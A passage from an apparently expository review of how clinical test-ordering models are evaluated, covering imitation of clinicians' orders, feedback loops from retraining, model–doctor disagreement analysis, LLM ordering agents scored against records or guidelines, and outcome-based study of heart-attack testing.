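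Scoring a ranked list of orders against guidelines leaves out much of what makes an order appropriate. The score measures whether the list suits a diagnosis such as pneumonia, but not whether it suits a particular patient, how many of the orders a doctor should place, or how often to repeat them. Doctors also write the guidelines, so the guidelines may reflect the same mistaken beliefs as the orders.

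The Stanford researchers' second standard was the orders given to patients who did better than expected. The lists learned from all clinicians scored higher again, with an average AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.87. But this standard still consists of clinicians' recorded orders, so a useless scan counts as good care if the patient did better than expected.

### The Stanford recommender in doctors' hands

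Doctors may use good suggestions badly, or they may ignore a recommender's bad suggestions and benefit from the rest. Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020), in *OrderRex clinical user testing*, asked 43 physicians to treat five simulated patients using a copy of the hospital's ordering software. For three randomly chosen cases, each physician also saw suggestions that OrderRex had learned from Stanford admissions between 2009 and 2014. For the other two, they had only the usual search box and order sets.

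Four physicians scored every order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate). They had also written the cases and were among the paper's authors. Their independent scores agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.51, so they met to reach a consensus.

The average score per order was 0.11 points lower with the recommender (95% confidence interval, 0.41 lower to 0.20 higher). On a 20-point scale, this rules out a large change in average quality in either direction. Physicians used the suggestions in 98% of the cases where they were available and placed about 9% more orders, with a median of 16 per case compared with 15.

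The total score per case rose by about 6%, but this isn't good evidence of better care. The total is a sum, so every additional order with a positive score raises it, even if the patient would have done just as well without that order. The scoring was also poorly suited to detecting overtesting, because no possible order had a negative score in the case of a cancer patient with a fever and very few white blood cells, and only one did in the case of a blood clot in the lung.

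The simulated cases were mostly emergencies with well-established treatment, such as bacterial meningitis. Most doctors probably know what to do in such cases, so imitation should work best there. Physicians in the trial were free to reject suggestions, so it provides little evidence about a laboratory that adds tests automatically. Kumar and colleagues themselves warn that a recommender could lead doctors to follow "common, but not necessarily good" practices, and that one additional order per patient could become expensive across a health system.

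### The Penn study

In the largest recent test of imitation, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania trained a neural network on records of 707,598 primary care visits by 63,176 patients aged 65 or over (*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*). The network predicts which of 669 diagnoses and 1,000 orders the clinician will record at a visit.

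The researchers' stated aim was to imitate clinicians. They argue that definitive labels are often unobtainable in primary care, where doctors make many decisions without a firm diagnosis. They therefore offer the model's output as a descriptive norm, a statement of what other clinicians would do, and not as the correct answer.

The model was trained on visits up to June 2021 and tested on visits from July 2022 to June 2023. The AUROC, averaged with every item counted equally, was 0.90 for diagnoses and 0.79 for orders. Without patients' earlier diagnoses, the figures fell to 0.65 and 0.66. A patient who had diabetes last year usually still has it this year, so predicting that diagnosis again is easy and tells the doctor little.

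The researchers also trained a second version of the model to imitate especially good diagnosticians. They asked 437 clinicians to name colleagues who were skilled at diagnosing patients with unclear symptoms, and 93 replied. They identified 25 clinicians from these nominations and continued training the general model on those clinicians' visits. This did not improve the model, whose AUROC for orders fell to 0.66 across all test visits and was 0.62 on the nominated clinicians' own visits.

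Some of what the model had to learn was probably clinicians' preference. The nominated clinicians ordered a comprehensive metabolic panel at 19% of visits, compared with 31% across the whole test set, and the smaller basic panel at 21%, compared with 10%. The combined rates are similar, at about 40% and 41%, so the nominated clinicians seem to have differed more in which panel they ordered than in the share of patients they tested. Streiffer and colleagues note that nominations may also reflect referral patterns or a more complex mix of patients, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise.

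For the blinded review, ten primary care clinicians read the charts of 799 visits. For each visit they saw one list of diagnoses and orders, chosen at random from those of the general model, the peer-nominated model and the real clinician, without knowing whose it was. They marked every item they disagreed with and added any they thought was missing, and the researchers counted both as disagreements. The researchers had decided in advance to call two sources equivalent if they differed by less than one disagreement per visit.

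| | General model | Peer-nominated model | Observed care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses listed (median) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Disagreements over diagnoses (median) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orders listed (median) | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Disagreements over orders (median) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Share of orders in dispute (median) | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The models' lists of diagnoses met the standard for equivalence, drawing on average about 0.3 more disagreements per visit than observed care. Their orders did not meet the standard, with 1.3 more disagreements per visit for the general model and 1.4 more for the other.

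The models listed more orders than the clinicians had placed, so reviewers would have raised more objections even if each order was equally sensible. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the orders also failed the test of equivalence when the researchers counted disagreements as a proportion. Reviewers may have raised some of the additional objections only because they preferred a different test, since clinicians can often use any of several tests to answer the same question.

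Reviewers seldom added a missing order to any of the lists. The observed care may have left out little, or the reviewers may have overlooked the same things as the clinicians. Streiffer and colleagues acknowledge that the review measured agreement with clinicians' judgement, not whether the diagnoses were correct. If most clinicians overlook a condition, reviewers can approve a model that overlooks it too.

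Streiffer and colleagues would copy practices that reflect shared clinical knowledge, broad professional consensus or efficient ways of working, and correct those that come from unequal treatment, failure to recognise a disease or uneven access to care. They name dementia, osteoporosis and depression as conditions where past practice may perpetuate disparities. The division is sensible, but the training data aren't sorted that way, and an ordering rate alone doesn't show whether the reasons behind it are good or bad. The researchers therefore call for expert review and expert-checked reference standards.

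### Removing bad orders before training

Developers could at least remove clearly wrong orders from the records used for training. *How artificial intelligence can help us 'Choose Wisely'* gives routine daily blood tests for stable hospital patients as an example of orders with strong evidence against them, and suggests that software might reject such orders when they reach the laboratory. Developers could apply the same rule to old records.

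Suppose 100 stable patients have similar records and 60 of them had a needless daily blood test, but the rule flags only 30 of the 60. A model trained on the original data gives such patients a score of 0.60. If the builders delete the 30 flagged cases, 30 orders remain among 70 patients and the score is 0.43. If they keep the cases but change the labels to 0, the score is 0.30. Changing the labels works better here because the model learns from the flagged cases that such patients should not have been tested, while deletion removes those cases from the training data.

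Both methods correct only overtesting. A rule that examines orders can't find a test that nobody ordered, and removing wrong orders without correcting wrong omissions pushes the model towards too little testing. To correct the omissions, the builders need a rule for who *should* have had the test. For patients covered by that rule, the label comes from a standard of appropriateness instead of from what clinicians did.

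If such a rule is reliable, a hospital can also give doctors the rule's advice directly. *Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering* describes a randomised trial of this approach among 280 general practitioners in Belgium. Doctors entered the reason for testing, such as fatigue or anaemia, and the software suggested tests from order sets based on published evidence. Ordering became more appropriate without an increase in diagnostic error. A model trained on past orders could still help with patients whom no rule covers, but the filter would remove none of those patients' orders.

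Experts can also screen a model's suggestions instead of its training data. ClinicNet's developers judged that having experts vet so many past decisions was largely infeasible, but the specialists in Ip and colleagues' survey had only 24 suggestions to review. A hospital could delete the vitamin D test for high TSH, which none of those specialists endorsed. Screening is practical for common problems with short lists of suggestions, but experts would be reviewing them for types of patient, so they wouldn't catch a suggestion that is wrong for one unusual child.

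### When the model's advice becomes training data

Medical practice changes, so a hospital will eventually want to retrain its model on recent records. Those records will include orders that the model caused. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which a model's training data depend on decisions based on its earlier predictions.

Suppose clinicians order ferritin for 40% of a group of patients, so a model trained on their orders gives the group a score of 0.40. If the laboratory automatically adds the test for anyone who scores 0.30 or more, everyone in the group gets it. The retrained model then gives them a score close to 1, although nobody has learned anything new about whether they need the test. In another group, which scores 0.20, doctors may order ferritin less often because they assume the laboratory will add it if it matters. That group's score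 would then fall, and the retrained model would appear more certain about both groups.

Optional suggestions have a weaker effect. If doctors accept them for half of the patients they would otherwise have left untested, the testing rate in the first group rises from 40% to 70%. The 9% increase in orders in the OrderRex trial suggests that even optional advice would affect later training data, though doctors may behave differently with real patients.

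Research on other kinds of model supports the mechanism. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender system that began without bias, but whose decisions made the outcomes it predicted more or less likely. After repeated retraining, it predicted the outcomes it had influenced instead of the users' underlying characteristics. Its errors grew until they settled at about 0.2, in opposite directions for two groups of users.

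Medical risk scores can fail in the reverse direction. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) gives the example of vaccination, which can lower the apparent risk of a disease so much that an updated model suggests people no longer need the vaccine. A successful risk score tends to make its own predictions wrong, whereas advice to order a test tends to make the predicted order happen. The second problem is harder to notice because the model gets better at predicting orders. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that success under repeated retraining can amount to making the population highly predictable.

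Labelling the orders that the model prompted helps, but it doesn't show what the doctor would have done without the prompt. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe retraining needs up-to-date data on care given without the model. A hospital can collect these data by keeping a hold-out set, a group of patients whose clinicians do not see the model's output. Those patients lose any benefit the model offers. The hold-out set works less well if the same doctors treat both groups, because they may apply habits learned from the model to the hold-out patients. Holding out whole clinics would reduce that problem, and the retrained model would then learn what clinicians do unaided, including their shared mistakes.

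## What disagreement between model and clinician shows

A hospital with a model of test ordering can compare the model's score for each patient with what the doctor did. The model's prediction and the doctor's decision may differ (*discordance*) or match (*concordance*). Discordance alone doesn't show whether there was a mistake or, if there was, whose it was.

### Disagreement is normal

Suppose a well-calibrated behavioural model gives each of 100 patients a 0.6 probability of being tested. Doctors will order the test for about 60 of them. If the hospital reads any score above 0.5 as "test", the model and the doctors will disagree about the other 40 or so, as the score of 0.6 already implies. If doctors tested all 100 patients, the disagreements would disappear, but the model would be badly calibrated.

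The score would be 0.6 whether the 40 untested patients had all had a ferritin result from another hospital the week before or their doctors had all forgotten the test.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model and clinician are expected to disagree in a share of cases equal to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's score. That share is 10% at a score of 0.1 or 0.9, and 50% at 0.5. With enough patients, even very unlikely decisions occur. If 10,000 patients each have a 0.02 probability of being tested, doctors will order about 200 tests. A hospital that audits such orders as outliers will flag them all, even if every order was right.

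### Working out who is wrong

To judge who is probably wrong when a model and a doctor disagree, a hospital needs to know how often each makes mistakes. Suppose there are two options for every patient, one of them right, and the doctor is wrong for 10% of patients and the model for 20%. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, only the doctor is wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of cases, and only the model is wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the doctor is wrong in 8/26, or 31%, of those disagreements.

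If *c* is the doctor's error rate and *m* the model's, the odds that the doctor is the one in error are

[*c* / (1 − *c*)] ÷ [*m* / (1 − *m*)]

In the example this is 1/9 divided by 1/4, or 4 to 9. If the two error rates are equal, the odds are even. A disagreement is therefore stronger evidence against the doctor than against the model only if the model's advice is usually better than the doctor's for patients of that kind.

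Error rates can differ a lot between kinds of patient. Suppose the doctor is wrong for 10% of patients of every kind, while the model is wrong for 5% of patients with typical anaemia and 40% of patients with long-term inflammation, which can raise ferritin and mask iron deficiency. The doctor is then wrong in 68% of the disagreements about patients with typical anaemia but only 14% of those about patients with inflammation.

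A model trained on doctors' orders copies some of their errors, so its errors are unlikely to be independent of theirs. The next table keeps the error rates at 10% and 20% and compares independent errors with errors that the doctor and the model often make on the same patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the doctor wrong | 80 | 20 |
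| Only the model wrong | 180 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Doctor's share of the disagreements | 80 of 260 (31%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |
| Errors among the agreements | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 80 of 860 (9.3%) |

When a model repeats a doctor's mistake, the two agree, so an audit that reviews only disagreements will miss it. For example, when doctors don't order ferritin for tired women with a normal haemoglobin, a model trained on those doctors' orders predicts that they won't, and the audit doesn't review these cases.

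For some patients, more than one choice is acceptable. Suppose either choice is acceptable for 200 of the 1,000 patients, and the doctor and the model differ on half of them. For the other 800, the doctor is wrong 10% of the time and the model 20%, independently, as before. The doctor and the model now disagree in 308 cases. The doctor is wrong in 64 of them (21%), the model in 144 (47%), and neither in 100 (32%).

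If the choice is among several tests rather than between testing and not testing, the doctor and the model can disagree and both be wrong.

To fill in these tables, a hospital needs to know *c* and *m*, not just how often its doctors and its model disagree. To estimate *c* and *m*, somebody has to judge cases by a standard other than the doctors' orders.

### Causes of disagreement and their signs

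Reading the patient's chart can often show why a doctor and a model disagreed.

| Cause | Example | Sign in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The doctor means to order ferritin and forgets, or selects the wrong test | The plan in the note doesn't match the orders |
| Mistaken belief or habit | The doctor thinks a normal haemoglobin rules out iron deficiency | The note gives a reason that the evidence contradicts, or the same order recurs without a reason |
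| Hidden information | The patient looks pale, or has just had the test elsewhere | A note, letter or scanned report contains a relevant fact that the model's data lack |
| Acceptable variation | The doctor decides to repeat the blood count in a month before testing further | The note contains a sensible plan, and colleagues handle similar patients both ways |
| Label artefact | The patient had a ferritin test, but the label is 0 | A result exists under a different time, test name or hospital |
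| Model error | The model gives a low score to a patient whose blood count strongly suggests iron deficiency | The facts that should have changed the score are among the model's own inputs |

Only slips and mistaken beliefs or habits are errors by the doctor. Even with the whole chart, a reviewer can't always tell what caused a disagreement, because doctors have little reason to write down why they did not order a test. Asking the doctor soon afterwards would help, although she might give a reason that only occurred to her later. Researchers can sometimes check independently for information that the doctor had and the model lacked, such as an electrocardiogram.

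McDermott and colleagues found a label artefact in their ferritin data after finishing the main analysis. The label counted only ferritin tests recorded at the same time as the blood count or later. In 541 cases, about 0.2% of the total, the ferritin sample had a recorded time shortly before the blood count, usually by one to three minutes, presumably because of when the tube labels printed. These cases were labelled 0 although the patient had had a ferritin test.

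Correcting these labels barely changed the AUROC, from 0.731 to 0.729. The labelling errors matter more in a search for missed tests. Doctors did order ferritin for these patients, so the model probably gave many of them high scores, and each high-scoring patient would look like one whose doctor had overlooked the test.

### Forty ferritin charts

McDermott and colleagues also read the charts of some patients about whom their model and the doctors disagreed. The February 2023 preprint and the journal version published that October report the same AUROC. The study used 288,427 blood counts from 137,451 patients who had at least one outpatient blood count during a single year.

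The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on 80% of the patients, used 10% to choose its settings and tested it on the remaining 10%. They repeated this with ten random splits and averaged the results. They left out results of other tests from the 30 days before the blood count, partly because doctors tend to order iron tests together.

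They compared the model with eight if-then rules. The rule described earlier, based on small red cells or a low haematocrit, caught 51% of orders, the most of any rule. At the same specificity, the model caught about 69%. But a rule loses specificity whenever it flags a patient whose doctor did not order ferritin, even if the doctor should have. So the comparison shows that the model predicts orders better than the rules, but not that it would choose the right patients more often.

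One of the model's most informative inputs was whether the patient had had a ferritin test in the previous two years. McDermott and colleagues attribute this largely to patients with a history of iron deficiency or its symptoms, and perhaps partly to doctors who tend to order ferritin tests. A patient who moves from such a doctor to one who orders the test less often could have a high score but no new test, even though their health hasn't changed.

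For the chart review, the researchers used blood counts that had been in the test data in at least one of the first three splits. Each test set held 10% of patients, so this was about 27% of the data, or 78,000 counts. From these they took the 200 highest-scoring counts without a ferritin order (all 0.52 or more) and the 200 lowest-scoring counts with one (all 0.047 or less), then chose 20 at random from each group. A pathologist read the notes and results for all 40 and judged whether each patient should have had a ferritin test.

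| Pathologist's judgement | High score, no ferritin ordered | Low score, ferritin ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Ferritin indicated | 10 | 1 |
| Possibly indicated | 2 | 4 |
| Probably not indicated | 3 | 4 |
| Not indicated | 5 | 11 |

The pathologist leaned towards the model in 12 of the 20 cases where the doctor had not ordered ferritin and 15 of the 20 where the doctor had. Several of the missing tests looked like oversights. In one case, the note recorded a plan to order ferritin, but the doctor ordered other iron tests without it. Some of the ferritin orders seemed to be mistakes or had no clear clinical basis.

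This is fairly good evidence that the model's most extreme disagreements with doctors include real mistakes by the doctors. It can't show how often doctors are wrong when they disagree with the model, because the researchers took the 40 charts from the 400 most extreme cases. At the threshold used earlier, where the model catches 51% of orders, it disagrees with doctors on 236 of every 1,000 blood counts, which would be about 18,000 of the 78,000 counts.

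The sample is also small. Of the 20 missing tests, 10 were clearly indicated, so the 95% confidence interval for the share that were clearly indicated runs from about 30% to 70%, even within the 200 cases from which the 20 came.

The review included no concordant cases as controls. If the pathologist would also have judged ferritin to be indicated for half of all untested patients with anaemia, the model's high scores would add little to a simple rule. The review also didn't examine patients with a low score and no order, who make up most of the data. If 2% of the roughly 68,000 untested patients outside the top 200 needed ferritin, clinicians would have missed nearly 1,400 tests in that group, compared with about 100 in the top 200.

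The reviewers were two of the study's authors, and its methods section does not describe blinding. A reviewer who knows that the model gave a patient a high score may look harder for a reason to test. The methods section also does not describe excluding notes and results from after the doctor's decision, so hindsight could have influenced the reviewers. Since doctors don't write down every reason for an order, some of the 11 tests in the bottom row may have had a good reason that isn't in the notes.

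The second pathologist independently reviewed about half of the cases. In the published comparison of 21 charts, the two pathologists chose the same category for 15, were one category apart on five, and were two apart on one. All 15 matches were "indicated" or "not indicated". The second pathologist agreed with none of the first's six middle-category ratings. The ratings therefore seem reliable for clear cases, but for borderline ones they depend on who reads the chart.

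McDermott and colleagues propose two uses for the model. When a doctor orders only a blood count and does not suspect iron deficiency, the laboratory could add ferritin if the score is very high. In the reviewed sample, this would have added 10 clearly indicated tests, 2 possibly indicated ones, and 8 that the pathologist thought unnecessary or probably unnecessary. When a doctor would otherwise order iron tests at the start just in case, the laboratory could skip ferritin if the score is very low. In the sample, this would have avoided 15 unnecessary or probably unnecessary tests but missed 5 possibly or clearly indicated ones. They say that both uses need further validation and that the model is probably not good enough to replace manual ordering.

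They also looked at the ferritin results of patients who had the test. The share with low ferritin rose almost steadily with the model's score, and low results were very rare in the tenth of patients with the lowest scores. This pattern suggests that doctors' ordering follows the risk of iron deficiency to some extent. The researchers presume that most of the orders in that lowest tenth were unnecessary, but a normal result doesn't make a test unnecessary, and doctors sometimes order ferritin to look for iron *overload*. The laboratory counted a woman's ferritin as low only if it was below 10, whereas the 2026 standard for most adults is 30, so some of the results reported as normal would now count as iron deficiency.

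### A review that would settle more

A better review would sample all four combinations of the doctor's decision and the model's, across the whole range of scores. Because the researchers would know how common each combination is, they could scale the reviewers' judgements up to the whole hospital. The next table does this for the 1,000 blood counts from the earlier ferritin example, using invented reviewers' judgements.

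| | Blood counts | Share that reviewers call indicated | Patients who need ferritin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders, model flags | 62 | 80% | 50 |
| Model flags only | 176 | 30% | 53 |
| Doctor orders only | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Neither | 702 | 5% | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 168 |

In this example, the doctors order 122 ferritin tests, of which 80 are needed. The model flags 238 patients, of whom 103 need the test. The model would find 61% of the patients who need the test, compared with 48% for the doctors, but it would lead to 135 unnecessary tests instead of 42. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed test does compared with an unnecessary one.

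A review of only the 236 disagreements would have found the doctors right in about 65% of them. That figure leaves out the 35 patients whom both the doctor and the model missed, and it doesn't show that the model finds more of the patients who need the test than the doctors do.

The reviewers should come from outside the team that built the model. They should not know what the doctor did or what score the model gave, and should see only what was in the chart when the doctor made the decision. Someone would have to remove mentions of the order from the notes, which is tedious but possible. The rating scale should include "either choice is acceptable", so that reviewers don't have to label an acceptable choice as an error.

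Reviewers could also rate each case twice, first with only the data the model had and then with the full notes. If the rating changes from "not indicated" to "indicated", the disagreement probably comes from hidden information. If it stays "not indicated", the disagreement more likely comes from habit, a slip or a reason that nobody wrote down.

To estimate a share near 50% to within 10 percentage points, such a review needs about 96 charts from each of the four groups, or nearly 400 in total. If two reviewers read every chart, that is about 770 readings, which is manageable for a hospital that plans to let a model add tests automatically.

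### When recorded orders are the answer key

Many evaluations avoid this work by treating the recorded orders as correct. This sets the doctor's error rate *c* to zero in the formula for disagreements, so every disagreement counts as a model error.

Suppose a doctor orders four tests, one of them unnecessary, and omits one that the patient needs. A perfect list would contain the three useful tests and the omitted one. It would have 75% precision and 75% recall when scored against the doctor's orders, whereas a list that copies those orders, including both mistakes, would score 100% on both measures.

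*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores test requests this way. Its system, DxEvolve, uses a language model to investigate patients with acute abdominal pain. It starts with the patient's complaint and history, requests examinations, blood tests and scans one step at a time, and then gives a diagnosis. It also writes short lessons from past cases and consults them in new ones. On 80 patients, it reached the recorded diagnosis 90.4% of the time. Doctors in an earlier study scored 88.8% on the same patients, though they had the full record from the start.

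The researchers compared the investigations DxEvolve requested with those recorded for 400 patients at a Boston hospital. They averaged four measures: whether the system requested a physical examination, how well its blood tests matched the record, how well its scans matched, and whether it requested the types of investigation in the usual order. DxEvolve scored 0.89 on average, compared with 0.68 for an older system. The paper describes precision for blood tests as reflecting the "avoidance of unnecessary tests", so any test the doctors did not order counts as unnecessary.

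Ren and colleagues also scored the systems against clinical guidelines. A system got full marks for starting with a physical examination, covering the recommended types of blood test and choosing a recommended first scan. DxEvolve again did better than the older system. These scores don't depend on what the patient's own doctors ordered, but the researchers didn't score the doctors' recorded investigations by the same rules, which would have shown whether a departure from the record was an improvement. The blood test score measures only coverage, so a system could get full marks on it by ordering every available test.

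*CAREAgent* (Hou, Huai and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which a language model writes complete hospital orders, including drugs with doses, tests, procedures and nursing care. A second language model extracted the reference orders from patients' records, and a third decided which of CAREAgent's orders matched them. The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. CAREAgent scored between 24% and 32% on three sets of patients, slightly better than the best competing system on each.

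A score as low as 32% could mean that the orders were bad, that they were reasonable alternatives, or that the reference lists were incomplete. One of the paper's examples involves a patient with a heart attack and a broken hip. The reference list contains eight tests and scans but no treatment, which is hard to believe for a heart attack. CAREAgent's list has seven entries, including aspirin and another drug to prevent clots. Only one entry, a bundle of blood tests, has any counterpart in the reference list, so the aspirin counts as an error. CAREAgent also left out the electrocardiogram on the reference list. This omission is more worrying than the added aspirin, but the score does not distinguish between them.

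Hou and colleagues had a clinician rate three systems' orders in 100 cases for completeness, feasibility, accuracy and safety, and CAREAgent did better than the other two on all four. A clinician rating orders this way can recognise a good order that is missing from the record. But the clinician didn't rate the orders of the patients' doctors, so the ratings can't show whether the system or the doctor was right when they differed.

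### Judging both sides by one standard

A University of Pennsylvania study, *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2025), judged both doctors and language models by the American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria. It used 117 patient scenarios from 100 admissions at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Two language models from 2024 read a shortened admission note with the patient's history and vital signs, and chose the best-fitting guideline topic. A program then looked up the scans that the guideline recommends for that topic. The researchers found the doctors' actual orders in the discharge summaries.

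| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of ordered scans that the guideline supports) | 58.0% | 61.5% | 39.3% |
| Cases with imaging when the guideline supports none | 6.90% | 6.90% | 7.76% |
| Cases without imaging when the guideline supports it | 3.45% | 6.03% | 6.03% |
| Scans per case | 1.83 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Overlap with the doctors' orders | 9.8% | 10.3% | |

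The last row shows how much the choice of standard matters. The overlap measure is equivalent to F1, so both models would have scored about 10% against the doctors' orders, yet they did better than the doctors when judged by the guideline. Some of the low overlap may be acceptable variation, since the guideline often supports more than one scan for a topic.

Doctors and models differed mainly over which scan to order. Their error rates were almost the same on whether the patient needed a scan. The difference in accuracy between Claude and the doctors was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). The difference between Llama and the doctors was not significant (*p* = 0.099), even though Llama's accuracy was higher.

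The standard also favoured the models. They took their scans from the same guideline that the researchers used to score them, so a model that chose the right topic was bound to be correct. When Claude recommended scans directly, without looking them up in the guideline, it was far less accurate on all five of the study's larger sets of cases. Yao and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 1% of physicians turned to the guideline first when ordering scans. The doctors therefore scored low partly because they weren't trying to follow it.

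The researchers also used the 2024 version of the criteria to judge orders from 2008 to 2019. If appropriateness depends on what people could know at the time, a doctor in 2010 can't be at fault for not following a recommendation that came later. The doctors had examined their patients and may have ordered some scans after seeing other results, whereas the models were given only the shortened note.

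To simplify the lookup, the researchers reduced each guideline topic to one typical kind of patient. For a suspected blood clot in the lung, they kept only the version for high-risk patients, for whom the guideline supports a scan. The guideline does not support a scan for patients at low or intermediate risk with a negative D-dimer. With only the high-risk version kept, a doctor who correctly avoided a scan for such a patient could be scored as wrong, and a model that recommended one could be scored as right.

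The two models' lists overlapped by 65.5% with each other, far more than with the doctors' orders. Both sets of recommendations came from the same guideline table, so this agreement isn't independent evidence in the models' favour.

The researchers then asked 23 medical students and 7 resident physicians to choose a scan from a menu of 1,150 for each of 50 simulated patients, at about one patient a minute. Each participant saw Claude's recommendations for a random half of the cases. Accuracy was 15.8% without the recommendations and 25.0% with them. The advice brought their choices closer to the guideline, but both scores were so low that the task probably did not resemble ordinary ordering closely.

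Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAMICDX*, compared five models with one neurologist on 71 neurological cases built from published case reports with videos of the patients. For each case, the models and the neurologist watched the video, asked about the patient's history, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. The researchers then measured how many of the decisive tests each had obtained, meaning the tests in the original report that supported the diagnosis or excluded an alternative.

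The neurologist obtained 18.5% of the decisive results, and the models obtained between 16.3% and 28.9%. If the models were compared with the record in the ordinary way, the original doctors would score 100% and the models would look far worse. Here a neurologist new to the cases scored about the same as most of the models, so a low score doesn't prove bad ordering. The cases were mostly rare or unusual, and the researchers identified the decisive tests after the diagnosis was known, so their list could easily omit a sensible first test for an ordinary patient.

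Matching more of the original tests also did not always mean a more accurate diagnosis. The neurologist was right in 35.2% of cases and ordered 3.1 tests per case, fewer than any model. MiniMax-M3 obtained slightly more of the decisive results than the neurologist (19.3%) but was right in only 25.4% of cases. The decisive results were still useful, as the models' accuracy rose to between 73% and 93% when Li and colleagues gave them all of those results.

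DynamicDx also needs results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. If those tests returned nothing, a model could infer the diagnosis from which tests had results. The researchers therefore filled the gaps with the results they would expect for the patient's condition, some of them written by a language model that had been given the diagnosis. This lets a model order a reasonable alternative test, but the result it gets is an educated guess. When the researchers neutralised these invented results, the models' average accuracy gain from access to the video fell from 14.9 to 10.1 percentage points.

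The share of decisive tests obtained can't show whether the other tests on a list were sensible or wasteful. To judge those, raters would need to see the neurologist's and the models' lists side by side, blinded to who wrote each one, as the reviewers in the Penn primary care study were.

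## Using patient outcomes to find out who was right

Expert reviewers can share the mistaken beliefs of the doctors they review. Patients' outcomes are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the decision. One patient's outcome may be luck, but if 15 in every 100 patients of some kind go untested and have serious heart trouble within a month, their doctors probably misjudged them.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer applied this idea to heart attacks in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), and revised their figures in April 2023. They use "heart attack" to mean a sudden blockage in an artery that supplies the heart. Two cheap checks, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a troponin blood test, can raise or lower suspicion of a blockage but can't confirm one. "Testing" in their study means one of two more expensive procedures. A stress test checks for signs of poor blood supply when the heart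 works harder, for example during exercise on a treadmill. In catheterization, a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries and injects dye to make a blockage visible. The cardiologist can open the artery with a stent, a small tube, during the same procedure.

### Two rules for testing

The study compares a rule that is best for society with the rule a physician follows. Both are versions of the test threshold. Let *b* be the patient's true risk of a blockage given everything the doctor can see, and *h* the doctor's estimate of that risk. The threshold *p*\* and the other symbols are the same as before, with *B* and *H* now including the cost of treatment. The rules are then:

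Social rule: test if *b* > *p*\*

Physician's rule: test if *h* > *p*\* − *v* / [(1 − *spec*) · *H* + *sens* · *B*]

The new term *v* is the doctor's private benefit from testing, such as a fee. In the earlier example the social threshold was 2.5 / 90.5, or 2.8%. If *v* = 1, the doctor's threshold falls to 1.5 / 90.5, or about 1.7%.

A doctor who judges risk correctly but earns this fee needlessly tests patients whose risk is between 1.7% and 2.8%. She still tests everyone above 2.8%, so the fee alone can't cause undertesting. Misjudging risk can cause both overtesting and undertesting, even with no fee. She won't test a patient with a 10% risk if she thinks the risk is 1%, and she will test a patient with a 1% risk if she thinks it is 5%.

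Finding both errors at one hospital therefore suggests that doctors misjudge risk. This inference depends on *v* never being negative. If some doctors gain from testing and others find it a nuisance, their pooled decisions could show both errors even if they all judge risk correctly.

### Letting a model choose where to look

The data cover 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a top-ranked US hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded patients who were 80 or older, had a poor prognosis (such as metastatic cancer or dementia), or had a recent known heart attack. Doctors tested patients after 2.9% of the visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% later had a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive test.

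They trained a model on three-quarters of the patients, using 16,405 facts available at the start of a visit. Its main label was whether a test led to treatment, so the model predicts yield rather than clinicians' behaviour. They then sorted the remaining patients by predicted risk and looked at what happened to them.

The outcome measured was treatment for tested patients and a "major adverse cardiac event" within 30 days for untested patients, meaning a heart attack diagnosed late, a dangerous heart rhythm or death. The model is used only to choose which groups to examine, and the outcomes are used to judge whether doctors made a mistake. A poor model might therefore miss groups that doctors had misjudged, but its bad predictions would not be treated as evidence that doctors were wrong.

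### Tests that found little

The next table divides the tested patients into fifths by predicted risk. The last column applies the same cut-offs to all patients, tested or not.

| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per life-year gained | Share of all such patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second fifth | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Middle fifth | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
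| Fourth fifth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

On average, testing cost $89,714 per life-year, well below the commonly used standard of $150,000. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculated that 62.4% of the tests failed to meet that standard, and that together these cost $265,114 per life-year.

The cost figures assume that treatment prevents 25% of the harm from a blockage, an estimate from randomised trials. With any value from 20% to 30%, the middle fifth stays above $150,000 and the fourth stays below it.

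Some of the waste comes from the choice of test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Appendix* (2021) estimates that stress tests cost more than $465,000 per life-year even for the highest-risk fifth of patients, while catheterization met the standard for cost-effectiveness in the top three-fifths. A hospital could therefore cut much of the overtesting by dropping stress tests, without any model of patient risk.

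### Why the model alone could not convict the doctors

Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group. The model's predictions conflicted with the doctors' decisions about the rest, but the model had learned the link between risk and yield from tested patients, so its predictions for untested patients were subject to the selective labels problem.

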